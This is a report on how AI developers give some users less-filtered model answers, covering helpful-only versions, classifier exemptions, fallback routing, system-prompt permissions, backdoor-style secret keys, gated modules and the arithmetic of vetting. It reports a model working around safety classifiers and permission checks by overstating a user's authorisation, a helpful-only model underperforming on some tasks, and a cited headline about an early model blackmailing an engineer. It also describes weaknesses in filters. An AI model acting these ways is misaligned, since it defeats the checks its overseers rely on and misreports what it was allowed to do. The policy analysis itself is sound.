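# Unfiltered AI answers for privileged users: who gets them, and how that access is governed

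## What it means for a model to answer some people and not others

Some users of artificial intelligence (AI) models get answers that the same models withhold from everyone else. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train and filter their public chatbots to decline certain requests, such as those for help breaking into computers or making dangerous pathogens. The same companies let certain staff, contractors, outside testers, vetted customers and government agencies use the models with some or all of those filters off.

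Security analysts, for example, ask every day what a piece of malware (hostile software) does, how it spreads, and how a network could detect it. But a good answer is dual use, because an explanation of how the malware escapes detection also helps whoever writes the next version.

A member of the public who sends the file to Claude Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic released in 2026, may well get a full answer. When Anthropic described the model's cyber filters in July 2026, it listed reverse engineering malware as a benign use and writing or debugging malware as a prohibited one. But the filters err on the side of blocking. Anthropic's October 2026 help page *Cyber Verification Program* warns general users that the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. If that happens on Fable 5, the conversation normally moves to a weaker model, with a notice and a label on the reply,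 according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

A security firm can apply for fewer interruptions. The later edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* puts malware analysis in the lowest of three tiers for verified professionals. The firm proves its identity, describes its work and attests that it has certain security controls, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Anthropic says approved users will still meet some refusals.

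An employee of the developer may face no filter. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that frontier companies often use versions of their models internally that comply with any request. Staff with the right permissions can also rewrite a model's standing instructions. Whether a given employee could send the malware file to an unfiltered version depends on the company's internal rules.

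The contrast is sharper with a riskier request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares answers at different levels of access. One prompt asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions. A second prompt asks for the exploit to run against a live address. GPT-5.5 declines this even for a vetted defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under stronger verification, builds the attack and shows that it works on a local test machine.

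### Weights and filters

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published, has 405 billion of them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that loading the model at its original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory, which is two bytes per weight.

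No single entry in a model's weights holds its knowledge of malware, so nobody can simply delete that knowledge. A model learns to explain hostile code from much the same text that teaches it to explain ordinary code, so training it to program well also teaches it a fair amount about hacking. Developers can leave some subjects out of the training text, but they mostly add filters afterwards.

Refusal training builds a filter into the model through further training that teaches it to decline certain requests. This changes the model's weights, but it affects what the model tends to do much more than what it can do. A safety classifier is a filter outside the model. Anthropic describes its biology classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks Fable 5 for a safeguarded task, or when the model produces a harmful output. A classifier can block the exchange or trigger a fallback,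 in which a weaker model takes over the request. It also catches harmless requests, partly because Anthropic sets a "safety margin" that accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

A helpful-only model is a version with little or no refusal training, which follows any instruction. Developers use it for research and to measure what the filters hold back. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past an early set of classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, after an average of 50 hours of effort. Anthropic then compared answers that attackers had extracted with those of a helpful-only model, counting the relevant details in each. The helpful-only answers scored higher on seven of the eight questions, on one by 9.6 to 6.0. The model could provide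 the extra detail all along, and the classifiers made it harder to get, though part of the gap probably arose because the attackers stopped as soon as they had a passing answer.

### The definition and its edges

A developer practises differential access to outputs when it permits one party to receive an answer that it withholds from another because of who is asking, even though both make the same request and the model has the same underlying capability in both cases. The party who gets the fuller answer is a privileged user, and the setting that switches off a filter for a named account, group or system is an exemption.

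Two models can have the "same capability" even if their weights differ. GPT-5.5-Cyber fits the definition because OpenAI's extra training was mainly meant to make it more permissive, and was not intended to improve its cyber skills significantly. A fallback also fits, because the public user gets a weaker model's answer only when the developer diverts a request that the stronger model could have answered.

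"Who is asking" means an identity or role that the developer has recorded. Someone who types "I am a nurse" may get a fuller reply, but anyone can type that, so it counts as part of the request's content. Someone who tricks a model into answering (a jailbreak) gets the answer without permission. "Unfiltered" nearly always means less filtered. Anthropic applies fewer cyber filters to verified security professionals, but it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

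*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses a related term, "differential access", for shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. This is narrower than the meaning used here because it concerns only cybersecurity and specifies defenders as the favoured group. It is also broader in that it covers early access to entire models and actively promoting AI tools to defenders who lack the means to adopt them.

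Withholding a whole model is a different practice. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview while outside researchers had only public models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on one test of cyber skill, while Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 38.1. No change to the outside researchers' permissions on the public models would have closed that gap. The distinction is less clear when a developer makes two versions of one model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses two designs. In one, reviewed users reach a model with a dangerous capability through a separate channel, and others get a version without it. In the other, everyone uses the capable model, and a permission check starts only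 when a request touches the capability. The second design is the plainest form of differential access. The first counts as differential access only if the public version still has the capability behind a filter, not if the developer has removed it.

Price and rate limits determine how much a person can ask. Solaiman and colleagues treat them under "resourcing", the money and hardware needed to use an available system. These limits can shut people out as firmly as any filter. At early 2025 prices, the graphics processors needed to run even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000. But a user who runs out of credit loses access to harmless answers as well as dangerous ones.

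Access to a model's weights or training data is different from access to unfiltered answers. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) distinguishes the aspect of a model that a developer shares (weights, data, outputs), the style of access (sampling answers, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying) and the group that receives it. With differential access to outputs, the developer shares only sampled answers, and the group that receives them varies. Someone who holds the weights needs no exemption, because further training can remove the refusals.

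### Three hard cases

A paid tier with a better model falls outside the definition because the subscriber is paying for a different capability. Selling the same model with a filter off is a different case. Anthropic's verification scheme comes close to this, since it excludes the free plan and opens its two higher tiers only to organisations on business plans. But payment only makes a subscriber eligible to apply, and one who fails the review keeps the filters. The scheme falls within the definition because access depends on the identity check.

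A delayed release withholds a whole model from the public for a time. It doesn't count as differential access while the public has nothing comparable, but it can become differential access later. Project Glasswing's members, for example, are organisations that had a model to themselves in the spring. Under the October 2026 rules, Anthropic moves them into the highest tier of its verification scheme. The scheme covers models the public can also use, such as Claude Opus 5.5, but the members get fuller answers because fewer filters apply to them.

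An adult-content setting, such as one that lets a chatbot write explicit fiction, is the most awkward of the three. If any user can turn it on, the setting is a preference and nobody is privileged. But if the company checks the user's age first, the same prompt gets different answers depending on who typed it, which meets the definition. It seems right to count this as privileged access, though the privilege is slight because most of the public can pass an age check. The company must still decide whose proof of age to believe and what happens to the records.

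### Structured access

The idea of releasing a language model in stages became widely known in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing fears of misuse such as the mass production of misleading text. It then released larger versions, followed by the full model in November. OpenAI controlled the size and timing of each release, but anyone could download a published version and use it as they liked.

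When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and let approved users send requests. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this arrangement and set out a theory of it. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents harmful use and stops the user from getting round the restrictions by modifying or copying the system. Because software is both information and a tool, he argues, a developer can't share enough of the information to allow good uses without also allowing bad ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies could be offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users couldn't run the chatbot until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. A developer who lets people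 use the tool without sharing the information avoids this problem, and can allow some uses, block others, and withdraw access later.

Shevlane also distinguished controls on use in the software from those in the procedure around it. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. Exemptions from filters developed from procedural controls. The term "structured access" is still in use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous use for the least capable systems and "structured access for vetted organizations and purposes" for the most capable.

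### The privileged users

Five classes of people and organisations now hold such access.

- Staff of the developer. Their access varies: Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they limit helpful-only models to employees who apply with a research need, and for a fixed time.
- Contractors who rate and test answers, some 50,000 of whom used Anthropic models without the biology classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
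- Outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that cyber evaluators work with reduced safeguards, since a filtered model would give a false reading of its own capability.
- Vetted customers, who enter through trusted access programmes such as the two cyber schemes above, or through individual exemptions of the kind that Anthropic was granting by May 2025.
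- Government agencies, as testers and as users. The UK AI Security Institute has run Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and government teams that attack systems in order to test them can apply to Anthropic's middle tier.

Privileged users can include AI systems, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts among those with "privileged access" inside a company. The model they use can also be available to the public. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use exclusively within the developing organisation, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects that this leaves out models that are also sold to the public. The objection is sound for unfiltered access, because an employee who turns off a public model's filters clearly has different access from the public.

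Giving only some people unfiltered answers raises the questions of who is accountable for that access and who is told about it. Misuse of a public product tends to come to light through users, researchers and the press, but Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals. The company that grants an exemption is often the only party able to check on it. Excluded users may not know that a fuller answer exists, or even that a filter has acted on theirs. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made one hidden safeguard in Fable 5 visible only after complaints.

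Finally, access confers power. A firm that can find software flaws faster than its rivals has an advantage, and so does the AI company that chooses which firms get access. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly restrictive access could centralise both decisions and benefits. Shevlane had anticipated this objection and argued that companies could hand the decisions to other bodies, or governments could regulate them. Anthropic has taken a small step in that direction by working with the US government to review every application for its highest cyber tier.

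## How one model gives different answers to different people

To treat an approved user's requests differently from everyone else's, a developer can train a second version of the model, exempt certain accounts from a classifier, choose which model answers a flagged request, write permissions into the model's standing instructions, or train the model to respond to a credential. Commercial products usually combine several of these methods. The choice affects who can turn a filter off and how many other restrictions are lifted with it.

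### Separately trained versions

The simplest arrangement is to keep two sets of weights. The developer copies a trained model, gives the copy less refusal training (or further training that makes it more permissive), and runs it under a separate name. GPT-5.5-Cyber and helpful-only models are copies of this kind. A list sets which accounts may use each model, and whoever administers the list can change who has access.

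A helpful-only model does not always comply fully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a helpful-only version that considered refusing, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions about risk. It ran much of this testing on an early helpful-only version and assumed, without comparing them directly, that the final model would have similar dangerous abilities.

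A helpful-only version also answers questions outside the user's field, so a security analyst can ask it about nerve agents as well as malware. The developer could train one version for virologists and another for security analysts, but each would need its own training, testing and servers. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers this impractical because a company might need dozens of variants. Separate training has a major advantage if the developer keeps dangerous text out of the public version's training data, because an attacker then has nothing to unlock.

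### Classifiers with exemptions

With a classifier, everyone can use the same model weights, and the system acts on the classifier's verdict for some users but not for others. Fable 5's cyber classifier works in two stages. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal calculations, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second language model. The system then uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of prohibited cyber exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, many-step tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

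For an exempt account, the system skips the check or disregards the result, so the staff who can edit account settings control which accounts are exempt. Anthropic counts "access controls for guard exemptions" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, so it regards the ability to grant exemptions as something to protect.

A classifier has to keep up with the conversation, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and Wybitul notes that attackers can exploit this gap. A probe probably narrows the gap because it uses the stronger model's internal state. Exemptions have a different weakness, since one setting can exempt a very large group, as it did with Anthropic's 50,000 contractors.

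### Fallback to a weaker model

Fallback relies on the same classifiers, but the switch sits in the software that routes flagged requests to another model.

Anthropic controls this routing in its own apps, where fallback to a weaker model is automatic. When a business builds a product on Claude, its software receives a block and a code for the type of refusal by default, but the business can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. So if two people ask the same question in different companies' apps, one may get an answer and the other an error.

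Sending flagged requests to an older model takes away only the newest model's extra skill, so any further protection has to come from the older model's own filters. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 took over flagged requests from Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests, but Anthropic's own tests suggest that this is too strong. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws, Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1% of the time and Mythos 5 83.8%. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. With filters off, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 points and Mythos 5 10.75.

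A company can also weaken answers without telling the user. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that weakened its answers about building advanced AI.

### Permissions in the system prompt

A system prompt is text that a company places before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Developers train their models to give priority to the developer's rules, then the system prompt, then the user's message. A firm that makes hospital software can write in the system prompt that its users are clinicians who need exact doses. The model will then answer more fully than it would on a public website, within the limits of the developer's rules.

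Anyone who can edit the system prompt can turn this setting on or off, including the developer's staff and every business that builds on the model. The developer knows which business holds the account, but it often has to rely on that business to say who the users are.

The model can misjudge how much weight to give the text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reported in May 2025 that early versions of Claude Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful system prompts, and would explain how to make explosives or fentanyl. Anthropic mostly trained this out, and in the process discovered that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent such answers. A training mistake like this weakens the ranking for every customer, whereas a mistaken exemption affects only the accounts it covers.

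Newer models still have the problem to some degree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. In rare cases inside Anthropic, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. System prompts can also make a model stricter. For example, the safety instructions on Anthropic's public website improved the same model's handling of harmful requests.

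### Models trained to respond to a credential

A credential is harder to make up than a claim to be authorised. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to reveal certain knowledge only when an authorised user put a secret key, a string of ten random tokens (fragments of text), in the system prompt.

The technique comes from a type of attack called a backdoor, in which someone trains a model to change its behaviour when it meets a hidden trigger. For each protected question, the researchers prepared a full answer and a refusal. They trained the model to prefer the full answer if the key was present and the refusal if it was absent, by reducing this quantity:

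loss = −log σ(β(P − R))

P measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model has become to give the preferred answer since this training began, and R measures the same for the rejected answer. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model drifts from its starting point. The loss falls as P rises relative to R. The key determines which answer counts as preferred.

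The researchers tried this on three of Meta's Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights. They first locked medical knowledge, using about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors and holding back a fifth for the evaluation. The Llama 3 version answered or refused as it should 99.8% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general ability, fell only slightly, from 65.2 to 63.9.

The lock held well for a broad subject but leaked more in the second, harder test, which covered particular facts. The researchers taught the models facts about 200 invented authors and then locked the facts about 20 of them. The Llama 3 version was right 94.75% of the time, but a model with no lock would score 90.91%, because only one case in eleven called for a refusal. The published precision and recall imply that the Llama 3 version answered about 43 of the 400 questions it should have refused.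 The smaller Llama 2 model answered about 69, and the larger one about five.

Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every protected question. That is hard to reconcile with the leaks when no key was present, unless the models treated a string of random tokens as a cue to refuse. This robustness test covered only random guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the design has one fixed key and two levels of access, and that a leaked key could unlock everything. Since all authorised users share the key, a log wouldn't show which of them had used it, and the company would have to retrain the model to change the key.

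#### Matching credentials to risk

Wybitul proposed in 2025 to keep the credential out of the prompt. A company would sort sensitive answers into categories by subject and risk, and choose how to verify users for each. In the study of pathogens, for example, basic knowledge would be open to all, gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse sensitive questions by default and tell users which credential they need.

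The company still needs a way to recognise the category. Ordinary classifiers could do this, but Wybitul also suggests building the categories into the model as "expert modules", small sections that each hold the knowledge for one category. The developer would first train the model to forget the restricted knowledge, then train a new model, with the modules added, to imitate the result. During this second stage, gradient routing would control where the new model stores what it learns. After each piece of training text, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which is a set of adjustments to the model's weights. The developer would send the adjustments from virology texts only to the virology module.

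Suppose a user asks which features of a viral surface protein human antibodies recognise. The model starts to answer and activates its virology module. A mechanism outside the model detects this, looks the user up in the company's database, and stops the answer if the user has no biosafety certificate. Keeping the module inactive would avoid detection, but the model could not then use the knowledge stored in it.

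Wybitul built none of this and calls the module method "entirely theoretical". The proposal's main estimate is that only about 0.85% of queries would face the extra step, even if every question about pathogens required verification. But that is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, and a working virologist would face it constantly. Wybitul also concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that harmless work also needs. In those cases, a company that sorts answers by subject would have to either block ordinary science or allow the harmful project.

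#### Tests of removable modules

A group mostly from the company AE Studio tested a close relative of the module idea in July 2026. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added modules from the start of training, so they had no need to make a finished model forget anything. Each modified layer of their model adds up the contributions of a shared core and several modules:

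output = core(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

Here h is the input to the layer, each E is a module, and each m is either 1 or 0. If the m for virology is 0, the virology module contributes nothing. The switch is a row of ones and zeros that the company sets for each deployment.

During training, virology text always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the core only some of the time, at random. Adjusting the core more often makes the model better at virology but spreads the knowledge into the part that everyone uses.

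The researchers scored each model by the fraction of a standard model's training needed to predict text as well as it did, so a score of 1 matches the standard model. They began with a small model trained on children's stories, treating four of the 48 story topics as restricted. It scored 0.95 on topics that were switched on, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately for each topic. When the module for one topic was switched off, the score on that topic fell to 0.61, slightly below the 0.65 of a model trained without such stories.

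The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights and gave them modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. These models again kept and lost the chosen abilities about as well as separately trained models did. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, larger models lost more of the restricted ability, while the abilities the researchers meant to keep suffered little. One training run replaced five and cost a fifth as much.

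The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 512 passages. The models resisted this about as well as models never trained on the restricted text. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited attack, and expect that more data or computing power would recover some of the ability. Their score measures how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to whether it could help someone make a weapon. They also set the modules in advance, so the experiments did not test Wybitul's idea that a module's activation could prompt a check of the user's credentials.

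*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) addresses how to check access, using a model that divides its work among many small expert networks, some of them private. A setting outside the prompt determines who can reach the private ones, and nothing the user types can change it, even text that imitates a system instruction. An auditor can also check which experts handled each token, but the paper warns that a clean routing record doesn't prove that the private experts do their task well.

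### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 step by step

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5, the public version, has new classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Mythos 5 runs without some of these classifiers. Anthropic first offered it to the members of Project Glasswing, which had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

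Suppose an engineer at a bank wants to know how serious a recently patched flaw in the Chrome browser is, and asks for a working exploit. On Fable 5, the probe flags the request, the second classifier confirms it, and Opus 4.8 takes over with a notice to the engineer. Opus 4.8 may also decline, since Anthropic recommends it for such work only together with the Cyber Verification Program. If the bank belongs to Glasswing, the engineer can send the request to Mythos 5, which attempts the exploit. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it gained the ability to run arbitrary code on more than half of them. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same tasks, after an average of 27 turns, which suggests that they often act partway through a task, once its purpose has become clear.

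Suppose a gene therapy researcher asks how a mutation would affect the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. Anthropic tested this skill and found it promising for medicine, but warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 sends the question to Opus 4.8, as it did with most biology and chemistry questions at launch. Joining Glasswing would probably not help, because Anthropic describes the members' version as having its cyber filters lifted. The researcher needs a third version, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on, which Anthropic announced as a plan on the same day. That version would again send the bank engineer's request to Opus 4.8.

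The filters triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both dangerous and harmless requests, so it doesn't show how often the filters were wrong. The rate was surely far higher for biologists than for novelists. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Among outside commentators, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters "quite sensitive", and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback as "sometimes comically" broad.

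Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways past the cyber filters. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across many requests. But that is only about half a working year for one person, and criminals who could profit from cyberattacks have a strong reason to spend longer. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

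Anthropic suspended both models after an export directive that June and later restored them. It has since updated the pair twice, narrowing the public filters each time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September 2026 that the public version could now search for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. It estimated that programmers using the Claude Code tool would see about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber filters. Some of that drop came from allowing vulnerability searches, so the figure overstates how much better the filters had become at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The biology filters triggered 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Research questions still went to a weaker model, now the newer Opus 5.

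The planned biology version became part of the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic runs with the US government. In June, Anthropic had promised to remove the biology and chemistry filters for approved researchers, but in September it instead offered them filters "designed for professional research and development". Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States.

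The 5.2 versions followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they again share one underlying model and that users get access to Mythos through the two verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer cyber blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks. Anthropic says the filters are as robust as before. If this cut in cyber blocks compounds with the earlier one, Fable 5.2 blocks cyber requests about a sixth as often as Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic measured the two cuts on different sets of products.

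Blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has newer Opus models, probably because a stronger substitute would defeat the purpose of blocking them. With its filters off, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, close to Mythos 5.2's 89.6%.

Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without passing the cyber verification if they use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. The exemption applies to the product, whose design limits what the customer can do with the model.

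### How the methods compare

The table gives SudoLM's secret key and the gated modules separate rows because they fail so differently.

| Method | Precision | Ease of audit | Damage if someone misuses the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate versions | Low, unless the developer trains one for each subject | Good for who used which version | High, often across every subject |
| Classifier exemptions | By subject and account, with some errors | Good if the company logs every change | High for the exempted subject, and one setting can cover thousands of people |
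| Fallback | As good as the classifier, but errors cost less | Good, since the system can label each diverted answer | Depends on how much stronger the first model is |
| System prompt | Flexible but unreliable | Poor, since the text doesn't show why the model accepted it | Moderate while other filters stay on |
| Secret key | Good for a broad subject, weaker for particular facts | Poor, since users share the key | High until the company retrains the model |
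| Gated modules | By subject, in small research models | Potentially very good | Limited to the modules that someone opens |

Classifier exemptions are the most practical of these methods today. They let Anthropic unblock biology for one group and cybersecurity for another without training a new model, and the company can correct an overly broad filter within weeks. Fallback suits the public version because a harmless question that triggers the filter still gets a decent answer.

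A company is also unlikely to hear about exemptions it grants by mistake. A wrongly exempted contractor gets answers and may never notice anything unusual, whereas a wrongly blocked biologist complains. The company will find the mistaken exemption only if it reviews its list, so the list needs an owner and each entry needs an expiry date.

Gated modules could allow better records, because the system could log which restricted knowledge went into each answer as well as which account asked for it. They would also limit the harm from a mistake, since opening the virology module to the wrong user would not give that user access to hacking knowledge. But nobody has shown that they work in a model the size of Fable 5.

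Stealing a model's weights would defeat nearly all of these methods. A thief who copied Mythos 5 would leave its classifiers and account settings behind on Anthropic's servers, and one who copied a model with gated modules would have every module. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Only a model that never learned the dangerous material would still be safe if stolen, but it also couldn't help vetted biologists whose work requires that material.

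## Vetted outsiders and the argument for fuller answers

The case for giving biologists and security professionals answers that the public can't get is a short argument:

1. Some knowledge is dual use, so a filter that withholds it from attackers also withholds it from the people who defend against them.
2. A filter that reads only the request often can't tell which of the two is asking.
3. Checking a person's identity and purpose adds information that the request lacks.
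4. A developer should therefore vet people, and give those who pass answers that it withholds from everyone else.

### Do defenders need dangerous answers?

Penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with the client's permission, need to know how attacks work. Routine work to fix software can require the same knowledge. In spring 2026 Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, the company and six outside security firms had by then checked 1,752 of these. About 9% were false alarms, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. To check a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, which can mean building part of an attack. Filters hinder this work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted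 new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates.

A sceptic can reply that most defenders need a repaired program, not the dangerous answer behind it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert. Anthropic has built products on this idea, including Claude Security. Even when Claude Security ran on a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

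This is a good reason to offer most defenders a product instead of an exemption, but some still need fuller answers. A penetration tester has to try attacks that the product's designers didn't foresee, and a researcher who studies a new kind of flaw can't specify the output in advance.

### What the request leaves out

When OpenAI launched its first trusted access programme for cybersecurity, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) pointed out that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to patch the code or from someone who wants to break into it.

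Modern filters, though, can track a long task across multiple requests and detect when it turns towards a live target. Anthropic's newer filters also block far fewer harmless requests than the filters it launched with Fable 5. If filters keep improving, identity checks might become unnecessary.

The user supplies nearly everything the filter reads, so a thief who has stolen a company's code can present it as his own and forge a letter authorising the test. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports Anthropic's view that bad actors also disguise dangerous biology requests as ordinary research. Better filters will settle more of the easy cases, but they can't recover a fact that isn't in the text.

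### What an identity check adds

A passport confirms someone's identity but not their intentions. An honest employee may later become dishonest or have their account stolen. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards listed abuse of exemptions as one way a criminal might get help with a weapon. The company judged this unlikely but still paid outside firms to look for black markets in leaked access keys, particularly keys from exempt organisations.

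The checks can also fail. By November 2026, OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected by the fault. It apologised and invited those users to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

Vetting can be useful even if it can't reliably judge any one person, as long as it turns away a larger share of attackers than of honest applicants. It also gives the company a name to investigate and an account to close. That probably deters an employee who could lose a career more than it deters a professional criminal using someone else's identity.

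### Does it follow that developers should vet?

Even if vetting works, attackers may soon get similar help elsewhere. In May 2026, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If one of them releases such a model without strong filters, everyone else's filters will inconvenience honest users and do little to stop attackers. Anthropic argues that a head start lets defenders repair important software first. The argument holds only while the head start lasts, and only if defenders use it to make those repairs.

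More worryingly, one attacker who passes the check could do more harm than all the honest users do good. Nobody has the numbers needed to say how likely this is, but an invented example shows how the answer changes with them.

### The arithmetic of vetting

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for fuller answers and 50 of them are malicious. The check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

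The check stops 45 attackers and admits five. It also rejects 995 honest people and admits 8,955. The share of attackers falls from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,800 users, but the company turns away 22 honest people for every attacker it stops.

To see whether this is worthwhile, suppose that each honest user gains $10,000 from the fuller answers. Then:

net benefit = (honest users admitted × $10,000) − (attackers admitted × harm per attacker)

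The harm here is the extra harm that an attacker does with the fuller answers, beyond what the same person could do without them.

| Extra harm per attacker | Admit everyone | Vet applicants | Admit no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $94.5 million | $89.1 million | $0 |
| $1 million | $49.5 million | $84.6 million | $0 |
| $10 million | −$400.5 million | $39.6 million | $0 |
| $100 million | −$4.9 billion | −$410.5 million | $0 |

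Vetting is the best of the three policies when the harm is between about $221,000 and $17.9 million. Below that range, the check loses more by rejecting defenders than it saves. Above it, admitting five attackers does too much harm, so the company should admit no one.

A stricter check remains worthwhile at higher levels of harm. Suppose it catches 98% of attackers but wrongly rejects 40% of honest applicants. It admits one attacker and 5,970 honest people, and is worthwhile until the harm reaches $59.7 million. It is better than the first check once the harm passes about $7.5 million. So it makes sense to have several tiers, with an easy check for answers that could do modest harm and a stricter one for the rest.

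An answer that helped someone cause a pandemic could lead to many billions of dollars in harm, and neither check is nearly good enough for answers that carry this risk. This may be why Anthropic gave approved biologists a different set of filters instead of removing the filters.

Real attackers also try more than once. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme apply again after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 90% chance of failing, an attacker who applied ten times would have a 65% chance of getting in. If all 50 did this, about 33 would succeed instead of five. Repeated attempts aren't independent, because the same false document should fail each time and a reviewer may recognise the applicant. But the calculation shows why a company should compare new applications with old ones.

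### Promote, manage or deny

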